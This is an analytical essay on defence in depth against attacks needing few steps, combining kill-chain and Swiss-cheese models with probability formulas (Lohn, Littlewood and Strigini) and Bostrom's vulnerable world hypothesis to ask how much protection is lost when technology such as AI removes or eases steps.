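# Defence in depth against threats that need only a few steps

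## Chains of steps and layers of safeguards

Defence in depth is protection by several layers, arranged so that if one fails, the others can still work. Reactor engineers, hospital managers and computer security teams all use it. Any society that wants to stop a small group from causing a catastrophe also uses it, though less deliberately. Its laws, inspectors and police have had considerable help from the difficulty of causing one. Many plans for mass harm need a long series of hard steps, and a group that completes one step can still fail or attract notice at each of the rest.

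If artificial intelligence makes some steps of an attack easy or unnecessary, the same layers of safeguards may protect less. This raises the question of how much of the protection came from the layers and how much from the difficulty of the steps. The argument rests on two ideas older than AI, that an attack is a chain of steps and that protection comes in layers.

### A harmful plan as a chain

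A step is one thing an attacker must accomplish for the plan to succeed, and the chain is the full series of steps. The idea comes from how militaries plan their own attacks. US military doctrine divides striking a target into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and calls the series a "kill chain", because a failure at any step interrupts everything after it. The US Air Force used the list to look for gaps in its own surveillance.

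Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, described the chain from the defender's side in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They were worried about well-funded groups that break into the networks of companies and government agencies and keep coming back for years. Their version has seven phases. The intruder studies the target, prepares a tool, delivers it, gets it to run, secures a lasting foothold, opens a channel through which to direct it, and finally carries out the purpose of the intrusion. Each phase depends on the ones before, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". They therefore concluded, against the common wisdom of their trade, that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders.

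Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to have something in place at every phase, rather than guard one link well, because breaking one link ends only one attempt and the intruder will adapt and return. They also thought that intruders would reuse tools, since building everything afresh each time is expensive, and that defenders could recognise whatever was reused. In March 2009 Lockheed Martin's team stopped three attempts by the same group. The last exploited a flaw unknown to both the software's vendor and the defenders, but the team could still stop it because the group had kept other parts of its method from the earlier attempts. This is the company's own account of attempts it caught, so it could not include any it missed. Still, it is a fair illustration of how little a brilliant improvement at one step may help an intruder who leaves the other steps unchanged.

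An attack that needs many steps gives defenders more chances to stop it, but they have to act on those chances. In late 2013 thieves took the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer. Congressional staff analysed the theft phase by phase in the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). They concluded that the company had missed several chances to stop it, according to *Senate report says Target missed opportunities to stop breach*, a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Automated warnings had gone off, and Target had not responded to them.

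### Steps and attempts

Security people also repeat a slogan that sounds like the opposite of this. Zeltser, a practitioner who thinks it demoralising and wrong, gives the usual wording: defenders have to be right all the time, and the attacker "needs to be right just once". The IRA used a grimmer version in 1984, after its bomb in Brighton failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. It told her that "we only have to be lucky once", whereas she would have to be lucky always. The *Irish Examiner* reprints the statement in *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*.

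The attacker and the defender each need only one success, but the two sayings are about different things. Hutchins and colleagues were counting steps within a single attempt, while the IRA was counting attempts. Suppose a thief wants to empty a stranger's bank account and needs the stranger's card, its PIN, and a mule account (an account in a third person's name, through which the money can disappear). With any one victim, the thief must get all three, while the bank has to block only one. But the bank has many customers, and the thief will be satisfied if the theft works on a few of them.

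People who argue about the slogan often switch between several counts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* counts routes, since its attacker needs just "one working path". Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, stated the slogan in terms of victims: an intruder who gets into one machine can usually reach the rest of the organisation. Bejtlich also described an "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding, and the signs increase as the intruder spreads. Slides from the software company Splunk (2022) make much the same reply, that attackers must get the entire attack right while defenders need to detect them only once. Bejtlich added a condition missing from the slides' slogan, that detection depends on being able to see what happens on the machines, and the security team often has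 no say in that.

The consequences of a failed attempt link the two counts. The IRA's boast depends on the attacker being free to try again after a failure. The organisation was, though the man who planted the Brighton bomb went to prison. Hutchins and colleagues assumed that each failure teaches the defender something. Having to succeed "only once" is not much of an advantage when one attempt takes years of work and most of a group's money, but it is nearly decisive for someone who can try every evening without spending or risking anything. Removing steps from a chain affects both counts, because each attempt has fewer places to go wrong (the chances of getting past successive steps multiply) and will usually take less effort and money, which allows more attempts.

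### Protection in layers

"Defence in depth" is also a military phrase. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), trace it to the strategy of slowing an advance with several lines of defence instead of relying on a single strong one. The NRC's *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, points to the French and German trench systems of the First World War. The front trench only had to delay the attackers and reduce their momentum so that the defenders could bring up reserves behind it.

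The engineers who ran the first plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, during the Second World War borrowed the language. According to Wellock, their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. The backup shutdown system had its own backup, which would have destroyed the reactor to save the people working there. In 1957 a government study of reactor accidents called for further lines of defence between a first failure and any danger to the public. The phrase "defence in depth" seems to have come into nuclear use at Hanford in 1958. It became established after Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, used it in a letter to Congress in 1965.

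Defence in depth took on a different meaning in nuclear safety, where, Drouin and colleagues explain, it stands for multiple, redundant and independent layers. They give the example of a ship with four reasonably reliable engines, which is less likely to lose all power than a ship with a single engine, however much care has gone into that engine. The ship is safer still if the four engines are not all of the same type. They concede that the term has never been used consistently in the NRC's own documents.

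Some safeguards, such as a trench, delay an attacker, which helps only if someone uses the time to respond. Others, such as a spare engine, take over when something fails, without anyone having to act quickly. Protection against deliberate attack uses both kinds, and a list of layers does not always make clear which kind each one is. For example, a vault door that takes hours to open provides delay. With no alarm and no guard within reach, it postpones the theft but does not prevent it.

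In *Human error*, the British psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known picture of layered protection, comparing each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and in real organisations, unlike in cheese, the holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. Disaster comes when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through. Some holes come from what Reason called active failures, the slips and violations of people on the spot. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, which managers and designers may have created years before. At Chernobyl the operators switched off one safety system after another, so a single crew opened the holes in several slices. When layers fail together for one shared reason, engineers call it common-cause failure.

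Reason designed the Swiss cheese model for accidents, and it needs some care when the danger is a person. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that the model directs attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". Unlike an accidental hazard, an attacker may study the safeguards, wait for a gap, or keep attacking the same safeguard until it fails. But an attacker can also be deterred or arrested.

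Perneger also found that people who use the model disagree about what is in it. The survey covered 85 volunteers, most of them in health-care quality work, who said they knew the model well. About nine in ten said that plugging a hole would make a system safer, but only about a third said that adding a slice would, though both answers fit the model. The sample was small and self-selected. Still, defence in depth consists of adding slices, so it is odd that so many people who knew the model did not choose that answer.

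### What was there anyway and what someone put there

Reason wrote of "defences, barriers, and safeguards" in one breath, and for accidents in hospitals that does little harm. For deliberate misuse it hides the thing that matters most. A barrier is whatever makes a step hard in itself: knowledge that few people have, a skill that takes years, material that is scarce. A safeguard is a measure that someone put in place to stop, slow or detect an attacker. (The concrete shell around a reactor, which engineers call a physical barrier, is a safeguard in this sense. Somebody built it for the purpose.)

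The closest published distinction to this one concerns privacy. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) disputes the view that privacy depends mainly on law. It argues that privacy is also protected by "structural constraints", physical or technological obstacles to what people can do, which may be explicit or latent. A locked filing cabinet is an explicit constraint. A latent constraint protects court records that anyone may read, but only by travelling to the courthouse and asking for the right box. Hardly anyone bothers, so the people named in the records have a fair amount of privacy that no one decided to give them. Putting the records online removes that privacy without any change in the law or any break-in.

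Barriers tend to disappear unnoticed, because no one owns or checks on them and no alarm goes off when they fall. A bank knows when its fraud-detection software is down, but nobody is alerted when a rare skill becomes common. An official who lists the layers of protection against an attack will probably include safeguards, which have names and budgets, and leave out barriers, so the list won't change when a barrier disappears.

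The bank thief shows how the two work together. To take a card from a stranger's pocket, the thief has to be in the same street and have quick fingers. These requirements are barriers because no bank arranged them. Most people's reluctance to lend their account to a criminal is another barrier. The bank has added safeguards: a telephone line for reporting lost cards, a cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs, a daily limit on spending, and a program that flags unusual payments. The PIN is a safeguard that has also become a step, since the bank introduced it and the thief now has to get past it.

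Suppose the bank decides to accept payments without a PIN. The rule about three wrong PINs still works, but the thief no longer has to enter a PIN. That safeguard was tied to a step, so removing the step removed its protection. The daily limit still applies, and the program still flags odd payments, because neither depends on how the thief got access to the money. These safeguards are untied, as is the shell around the reactor, which contains a release regardless of what started the accident.

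Now suppose the bank goes further and accepts the number printed on the card in place of the card. This removes a barrier, because the thief no longer has to be in the street. Less obviously, it also makes the telephone line much less useful, even though the bank has not changed the line. Customers ring it when they find their card missing, but a thief who needs only the number can leave the card in the customer's purse.

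Safeguards can be untied to different degrees. The daily limit covers every way of spending from that account but does nothing about a loan taken out in the customer's name. Tied safeguards are no worse in general. As long as payments need a PIN, the rule of three tries is cheap and very hard to beat by guessing, whereas a program that looks for unusual payments will miss some thefts and annoy some honest customers. Defenders have good reason to tie safeguards to the hardest steps. A step at which most attempts fail is a bottleneck, and the people struggling with it are likely to be few, slow and conspicuous, so it is a sensible place to keep watch. A technology that makes this step easier can therefore remove both the obstacle and the defenders' chance to spot attackers there.

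When technology removes steps from a harmful chain, how much protection is lost, both in barriers and in the safeguards tied to those steps? Under what conditions can the remaining layers still stop an attacker who needs only a few steps?

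## How the number of steps sets the chance of success

How much protection disappears along with a step is partly a matter of multiplication. An attacker has to get through every step, so the chance that a plan succeeds is the chance of passing step one, times the chance of passing step two given success at step one, and so on to the end of the chain. For a chain of n steps, writing p1, p2 and so on for the pass probabilities:

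P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this product to estimate how much harm AI might add to cybercrime. They point out that it is the chain rule of probability, which holds whether or not the steps are independent, because each pass probability is conditional on success at every earlier step. But hardly anyone can measure how people do at step five among those who passed steps one to four. In practice, modellers estimate each step separately and multiply the results, which assumes the steps are independent. Anterola and colleagues concede that they neglected correlation between stages.

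### Six steps, four steps, two steps

Suppose every step in a chain has a pass probability of 0.3. This number illustrates the arithmetic and does not come from any real plan.

| Steps in the chain | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 8% | 56% |
| 2 | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% |

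The figures for repeated attempts come from a formula in Lohn (2025), *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a mathematical paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET):

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

In Lohn's formula, n is the number of defences and p is the chance that a single defence "fails or is irrelevant". One attempt succeeds with probability p^n, so it fails with probability 1 − p^n. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. The table applies the formula to steps instead, treating each step as one obstacle that combines its barrier and its safeguards.

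A single attempt at the two-step chain is more likely to succeed than a hundred attempts at the six-step chain. Attackers would need about 950 attempts at the six-step chain for an even chance of at least one success, compared with 86 at the four-step chain and eight at the two-step chain.

Lohn draws an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. When the probabilities are small, the number of attempts that a set of defences can withstand is roughly L divided by p^n, so it grows exponentially as defenders add layers. With ten rather poor defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attackers have only a 0.1% chance of a breach. To hold the risk at 0.1% against a million attackers, the defenders would need about 25 such defences. Removing layers has the opposite effect. If four of the ten defences are lost, the five attackers' chance rises from 0.1% to about 3%. Lohn also notes that weakening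 defences has the same effect as an exponential increase in attacks. The optimism therefore depends on defenders being able to add layers at least as fast as technology removes them. A company can add a layer by buying another security product, but it is much harder to see how anyone would replace a barrier that nobody built.

The right-hand columns also depend on what counts as an attempt. Lohn treats attempts as independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the others fail. When Lohn wrote, in April 2025, large automated attacks were not independent in this way. A worm that repeats one trick against one target typically fails every time or succeeds every time, so it counts as a single attempt, however many copies are running. Lohn was concerned that AI agents might be inventive enough to make each attack different. A hundred groups belong in the right-hand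 columns if they have ideas of their own, but near the "one attempt" column if they all follow the same flawed plan.

More attempts also raise the attacker's chance of being discovered, as Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). The formula does not account for this, or for attackers who learn from their failures and would therefore do better than it predicts.

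### What a safeguard is worth when a step goes

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It again uses a product, multiplying together each layer's chance of missing the attack on the assumption that the layers fail independently. This works as long as the layers stay in place, but it does not cover the case in which a layer works perfectly and the attack plan no longer includes the step it guarded.

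To deal with that case, we have to split the pass probability in two. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021), which models how attackers move through a computer network, multiplies the raw chance of managing a step by the chance of escaping detection, assuming the two are independent. The raw chance depends on the barrier, and the chance of escaping detection depends on the safeguard. A pass probability of 0.3 might then be the product of a 60% chance of managing the step and a 50% chance of escaping detection. A new tool that makes the step trivially easy raises the pass probability to 0.5, because the safeguard is still there, while a tool that makes the step unnecessary raises it to 1.

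Removing a step from a chain can weaken protection in two ways that are easy to confuse. Total protection falls in any chain of unrelated steps, because a number below one drops out of the product. The same improvement in the remaining safeguards can also reduce the attacker's chances by less than before, but only if those safeguards are tied to steps.

Suppose a government improves the safeguards at every step enough to halve the attacker's chance of passing each one, from 0.3 to 0.15. This cuts the chance of success 64-fold over six steps, from about 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 88,000, but only 4-fold over two steps, from 9% to a little over 2%. If the government instead adds a single layer that is not tied to any step and stops half of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the attacker's chance of success halves however many steps the chain has.

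The untied layer prevents more successes on a short chain. Out of every hundred attempts, it prevents 4.5 successes on average if the chain has two steps, but only about 0.04 if it has six, because attempts at the longer chain rarely succeed even without the layer. Against a persistent attacker, though, halving the chance of success per attempt is far from enough. Over 100 attempts at the two-step chain, the untied layer reduces the chance of at least one success from over 99.9% to 99%. The six-step chain gave a 7% chance with no extra layer. To match that on the two-step chain, the layer would have to stop all but one in about 120 of the attempts that reach it and would otherwise succeed, and few safeguards against people are that good.

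CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* advises policymakers to reduce biological risks by "layering safeguards across multiple steps". This is sensible advice because modest improvements multiply, as the 64-fold figure shows. But they multiply only across steps that attackers still have to take, so a programme that relies entirely on layering becomes much weaker as the chain of steps gets shorter.

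### When only the hardest step counts

A group's success at one step is related to its success at the others, although the calculations so far treat the steps as independent. A group with money, patience and technical training will probably do well at most steps, and a group without them will do badly at most.

A rival model takes this to its extreme by ranking all would-be attackers from most to least able and giving each step a cut-off in that ranking. For example, 90% of attackers might be able to pass the first of three steps if they faced it alone, 80% the second and 5% the third. The most able 5% can pass the third step, which is the hardest, so they can pass the other two as well. Everyone else fails at the third step or earlier. The chance of success is therefore 5%, and the two easier steps don't affect it.

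| | If the steps are unrelated | If the same attackers pass everything |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps in place | 3.6% | 5% |
| Without the 90% step | 4% | 5% |
| Without the 5% step | 72% | 80% |

Both models follow the chain rule. In the rival model, the attackers who pass the 90% step are more capable on average than the whole field, so 89% of them pass the next step, compared with 80% of the whole field. Multiplying the pass rates among attackers who reach each step (0.9, 0.89 and 0.0625) gives the correct overall chance of 5%. It would be wrong to multiply pass rates measured on all attackers.

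The models differ most when the steps are equally hard. If 30% of attackers can pass each of six steps, and the steps are unrelated, the success rate is 0.07%. If the same 30% can pass every step, the success rate is 30%, whether the chain has six steps or one. Removing steps from such a chain doesn't weaken the defence, because the extra steps added no protection. An official who multiplied the six pass rates together would underestimate the success rate for this chain by a factor of about 400.

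A chain can never be easier than its hardest step, so the chance of success for the three steps in the table is at most 5%. It could also be lower than 3.6%, or even zero, if the people who can manage the hardest step tend to be bad at the others. For example, a brilliant specialist might be unable to organise anything or keep a secret.

Most real chains presumably lie somewhere between the two models. Lohn's earlier paper, *The Basics of Blockade and Delay* (2019), offers a simple way to set the position. It allows for defences that share weaknesses by multiplying the result by a dependence factor f for each layer after the first, so the chance of getting past n layers becomes f^(n−1) × p^n. With f = 1 this is the ordinary product. With f = 1/p it is p for any number of layers, which is the hardest-step answer. If p is 0.3 and f is 1.5, the success rate is about 0.6% for six steps and 13.5%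 for two. Removing four steps therefore still raises the attacker's chance of success 24-fold, compared with 123-fold when f = 1.

*Who Should We Fear More* (2020), a mathematical paper on deliberate biological attacks, models individual actors. In its model, an actor's chance of success at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, from almost zero for the weak to almost certain for the strong. Weak actors far outnumber strong ones. When the steps differ in difficulty, the overall chance of success is limited mostly by the hardest one.

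The paper also finds that an attack needing many steps is probably the work of a powerful actor, even though weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. Suppose there are 1,000 weak groups, each with a 10% chance of success at every step, and one strong group with a 90% chance. With six steps, the expected number of successes is 0.001 for all the weak groups combined and about 0.5 for the strong group. With two steps, it is 10 for the weak groups and 0.8 for the strong one. The weak groups become the more likely source when the number of steps drops from four to three. A government that watches a handful of powerful organisations may therefore be doing the right thing against threats that need many steps, but almost the wrong thing against those that need only a few.

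With the same invented numbers, an analyst who relied on the average would badly underestimate the chance of success. The average chance at any one step across all 1,001 groups is about 10%. Multiplying six of those chances together gives one success in about a million attempts, but the actual rate is one in about 1,900, and nearly all the successes come from the strong group.

The better model depends on why attackers fail. If every step mainly requires money, a group that can afford the most expensive step can afford them all, and the hardest-step model is about right. If the steps require unrelated skills, or if each depends heavily on luck, the product of the steps' chances of success is a better guide. Under either model, easy steps add very little protection. A six-step plan with five trivial steps is about as likely to succeed as the remaining step alone, so the number of steps is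 a poor measure of how much protection the chain gives.

It also means that the assumption of equal steps, which Lohn makes and the first table uses, needs some care. Lohn calls the assumption conservative, and it does err on the side of overstating the level of risk. Two defences that each fail half the time let through a quarter of attacks, whereas one that always fails and one that never fails have the same average and let through nothing. The steps of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 average 0.58, and three unrelated steps of 0.58 would give the attacker a 20% chance, compared with the true 3.6%. But the assumption can understate the effect of losing a step, because it spreads the protection evenly. Removing one of three equal steps of 0.58 raises the attacker's chances by a factor of 1.7, while removing the 0.05 bottleneck from the actual steps raises them by a factor of 20.

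### Several ways through one stage

A single pass probability can also hide the fact that a stage has more than one way through. The attacker then fails at the stage only if every route fails. If the routes are independent and the attacker can try them all, the chance of getting through is, as Anterola and colleagues set it out, 1 minus the product of the routes' failure probabilities. For three routes with success probabilities r1, r2 and r3:

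p = 1 − (1 − r1) × (1 − r2) × (1 − r3)

An attacker with three routes through a stage, each of which works 30% of the time, gets through about 66% of the time. Someone who had studied only one route would have estimated 30%. If all six stages of a chain were like this, the attacker would have about an 8% chance of completing it, instead of the 0.07% chance with one route per stage.

Even if the defenders close one of the three routes completely, which is the most any safeguard on that route could do, the attacker still gets through the stage 51% of the time. A safeguard on one route is therefore more fragile than one that covers the whole stage, because attackers can avoid it by taking another route, even if the stage itself has become no easier. New technology may also add a route without making the old ones easier. A review that only checks whether each existing safeguard still works would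 miss the new route.

The formula can overstate the attacker's chances. It is accurate only if the attacker can still try the other routes after failing on one. If the attacker can try only one route, the chance of success is that of the best route. And if the same underlying difficulty affects all three routes, a group that fails on one will probably fail on the others too.

Attackers' ability to choose creates a more basic problem for any model of this sort. An event tree is a diagram that branches wherever events could go either way, with a probability on every branch. The US Department of Homeland Security used such trees to assess the risk of bioterrorism in 2006. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a review by the US National Academies, concluded that event trees alone are insufficient for modelling terrorism. An attacker who studies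 the safeguards can choose the weakest path, so defending one branch can change the probability on the branch beside it. The product formula is still valid for whichever path the attacker takes, but the probabilities in it are not fixed.

### Removed, eased, speeded up or merged

People often say that AI "removes steps" when they mean something milder. Technology can affect a step in at least four ways, each with different consequences for the attacker's chances and for the safeguards.

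A step is removed when the attacker no longer has to do it, as when the bank stopped asking for a PIN. Its pass probability drops out of the product, and any safeguard tied to the step is lost too.

A step is eased when it remains necessary but more attackers can manage it. Easing raises the pass probability, but not beyond what the safeguard allows. In the earlier example, the pass probability of 0.3 was the product of 60% for the barrier and 50% for the safeguard, so easing could never raise it above 0.5. A defender who sees a step getting easier can still strengthen the safeguard there, which is no longer possible once a step has been removed.

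Speeding up a step may leave its pass probability unchanged but allow more attempts in the same time. If a whole attack becomes ten times faster, the number of attempts, N, rises tenfold. For the chain with pass probabilities of 0.3, that helps the attacker nearly as much as removing two steps, which raises the chance of success 11-fold. Speeding up only one step has a smaller effect. If six steps take a month each and one becomes instant, the attacker can fit only a fifth more full attempts into a year. Speed also leaves less time for anyone to notice the attack, which matters a great deal where safeguards work by delay.

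Steps can also merge, when one action accomplishes what used to take two. Lohn's model allows for changes in the number of defences, in their hardness and in speed, but not for merging. The effect of merging depends on how hard the combined step is. If two steps with pass probabilities of 0.3 merge into one with a pass probability of 0.09, the chain is shorter but just as hard to complete. If the combined step has a pass probability of 0.3, the attacker gains as much as if one of the two steps had been removed. In either case, the defenders lose whatever they had placed between the two steps, such as a check when the product of one step was handed to the people doing the next.

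A shorter list of steps is weak evidence by itself that an attack is more likely to succeed. The attacker may now be able to skip something difficult, but the list may also just describe the same difficult work in fewer steps.

### A chain with almost no steps

At the extreme, a threat needs so few steps that there are hardly any probabilities to multiply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such a case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in a thought experiment called "easy nukes". After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

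In this alternative history, Szilard couldn't explain the danger to colleagues without spreading the secret. The government could close every physics department, but some of the dismissed students would wonder why, and a few would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Cities would be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen. Harsh surveillance would follow, and people would abandon the cities. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order break down altogether.

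"We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard," Bostrom concludes. That difficulty was itself a barrier to their spread. Governments have since added treaties and other safeguards, but many of these depend on the material being scarce and hard to produce in secret, so they would be of little use against a nuclear bomb made of household goods.

As n falls to zero in Lohn's formula, p^n rises to 1. L is then 1 if anyone makes even one attempt, and Bostrom thinks somebody would. A person picked at random has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Even if that chance is very small, some people among billions would want to. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

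On Bostrom's account, whether a short chain leads to catastrophe depends on how much damage each success does. If anyone could make a powerful nuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilisation would be in danger, because hundreds of people might each destroy a city. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one bulky and much smaller bomb, most cities might survive. But if the same five people could, in the same year, make a weapon that could kill billions in a single use, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Anterola and colleagues include the same trade-off in their equation for expected harm, which multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. If a single success would be catastrophic, even a fairly long chain can be too short to give enough protection.

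Bostrom derives the "vulnerable world hypothesis" from such cases. According to this hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world acquires much stronger policing and global governance than it has now. The main remedies that Bostrom discusses are untied. Very effective preventive policing, for instance, is aimed at the person, so if it worked, it would work whatever the weapon and however few the steps. It would also require surveillance on a scale that most people would find appalling. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and does not try to prove it, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

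The economist Robin Hanson replied to a draft of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson wrote that many people in technology were saying small groups could do more and more damage, but that nobody had produced a data series to show it. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend in the lethality of weapons and found no strong one for small actors, partly because the heavier weapons "require big support teams". In other words, using those weapons still took many steps. Hanson also objects to making policy from extreme cases, and complains that Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of stronger government.

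The objection about government seems right, and Bostrom more or less admits the omission. The missing trend is evidence against the claim that destruction has been getting steadily easier, but it is much weaker evidence against "easy nukes", which is about a sudden discovery. If the hardest step stops most attempts, the damage that small groups can do might stay flat for centuries while the other steps get easier, then jump when the hardest one becomes easy.

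The fact that nobody has stumbled on a very easy way to cause a catastrophe is weak evidence that none exists, as Nielsen (2023) explains in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter ever arise by chance, whereas people who understand what they are doing can search in the right place. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would have no reason to fear one, but once they had learned enough chemistry, any of them could set the whole landscape alight. Whether an easy way to cause a catastrophe exists may therefore depend on accidents of the local environment as well as on the laws of physics. None of this is evidence that one exists on Earth. Nielsen calls the opposite view, that such capabilities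 are extremely unlikely ever to arise, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", and treats the vulnerable and friendly worlds as the ends of a continuum.

Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* is broadly sympathetic to Bostrom but questions two parts of his account. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Ćirković replies that engineers develop technologies through steps they can explain, mostly from neighbouring technologies, so it should be possible to map where the dangerous ones lie before anyone develops them. Such a map would be useful if it worked, but a sufficiently detailed one might also help people who want to cause harm. Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. People join it because of what has happened to them, and he thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies, including heavy-handed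 surveillance, produce many of them. This would make N in Lohn's formula depend partly on politics, and N is the main thing left to reduce when a chain has almost no steps.

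## When layers hold and when they fail together

Most plans have more steps than the one in Bostrom's thought experiment. When an attacker still has several layers to get past, the best argument for relying on them comes from Lohn, who used the blocking formula to argue that a few more layers can offset an exponential rise in the number of attacks. This argument works only if the layers are independent, a word people use in several senses.

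### What "independent" has to mean

Early papers on reliable software used "independent" to describe teams, the versions of a program they wrote, and the way they hoped those versions would fail. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, point out that only the last use has a formal definition. Two layers are statistically independent if the failure of one doesn't change the other's chance of failing. If two versions each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini call claims of such independence "rarely (if ever) correct". Buying from separate suppliers doesn't guarantee it, because both products may have trouble with the same attacks.

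Two layers can fail together even when nothing connects them. Suppose a company runs two programs that look for intruders, and each misses 10% of attacks. Each program misses 1% of familiar attacks, which make up 90% of the total, and 91% of unfamiliar ones, which make up the rest. For any particular attack, one program's failure has no effect on whether the other fails. Both therefore miss about 0.01% of the familiar attacks and 83% of the unfamiliar ones. That comes to 8.3% of all attacks, rather than the 1% that multiplying 10% by 10% would suggest. Adding the second program reduces missed attacks only from 10% to 8.3%, and an attacker who uses only unfamiliar attacks will get past both programs 83% of the time.

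Littlewood and Strigini give the general formula:

P(both fail) = QA × QB + covariance

QA and QB are the average failure rates of the two layers. The covariance is positive if the two layers tend to miss the same attacks. In the example, the product of QA and QB contributes 1% and the covariance contributes 7.3%.

The covariance can also be negative, which is better than independence. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack. One program misses 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, and the other program does the reverse. Each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.36% of either kind, so an attacker gains nothing by switching from one kind to the other. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want each layer to be "especially strong against those threats most likely to penetrate the other layers". To choose layers this way, defenders have to know how often each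 layer misses each kind of attack. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, most published tests of intrusion detectors gave only averages.

Whether a set of defences is independent also depends on the attack. The internet had thirteen root name servers, which help computers find one another's addresses. Physically destroying all thirteen would take almost thirteen times the effort of destroying one, and guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each would take thirteen times the effort of guessing one. But a flaw in software that all the servers shared would let an attacker into all of them for hardly more work than getting into one.

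Similarity among attackers, by contrast, helps the defender, as with the worm that repeats one trick. In an earlier paper, Lohn found this effect stronger than that of similarity among defences, and expected it to be common because hackers form close communities.

### Layers that only buy time

Some layers, like the trench and the vault door, only delay an attacker until someone responds. In Lohn's model of this strategy, defenders have a constant chance per hour of noticing an intruder at work. If λ is the rate of detection, τ the time an attacker needs for each layer and n the number of layers, the chance of getting past one layer unnoticed is e^(−λτ). The chance of getting past all of them is:

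P = e^(−λτn)

Imagine a museum whose guards take ten hours on average to notice a burglar, so λ is 0.1 per hour. Six locked doors stand between the street and the paintings, and each takes five hours to open. The burglar has to work unnoticed for 30 hours and has a 5% chance of doing so. A drill that halves the time per door would cut the total to 15 hours and raise the chance to 22%. Removing three of the doors instead would have the same effect.

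A technology that halves the time each layer takes therefore weakens this kind of defence as much as one that removes half the layers, because the formula depends only on the product τn, the total time the attacker spends where someone might notice. If the drill made every door ten times quicker to open, the burglar's chance would rise to 74%.

Defenders can offset faster attacks by detecting them sooner. If attack and detection speed up by the same factor, each attempt's chance of success stays the same, though attackers can fit more attempts into a year. On Lohn's assumptions, defenders can handle the extra attempts with fairly few extra layers. When detecting an attacker takes as long on average as getting past a layer, about 21 layers keep the chance of any success at 0.1% against a million attempts, and 35 layers do so against a trillion. But if attackers alone become twice as fast,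 defenders need 42 layers against a million attempts, so doubling the attackers' relative speed adds more layers than a millionfold increase in attempts.

Lohn gives some reasons to doubt that attackers alone will speed up. Much of a computer intrusion is already automatic, some of it has to wait for a human victim to respond, and intruders often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also slow intruders down by requiring a person's approval for risky actions or locking an account after failed login attempts.

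### Attackers who learn from failure

Under the blocking formula, an attacker starts over with every attempt. In Lohn's third model, once an attacker has broken a layer, it stays broken for that attacker. Each try at a layer succeeds with probability p, so the expected number of failed tries is (1 − p)/p for one layer and n(1 − p)/p for all n layers.

With fifteen layers and a 5% chance of passing each one, an attacker who keeps their progress through earlier layers can expect 285 failed tries. An attacker who must pass all fifteen in one go would need about 33 billion billion attempts on average. Learning removes the exponential protection because each layer then adds to the attacker's work instead of multiplying it.

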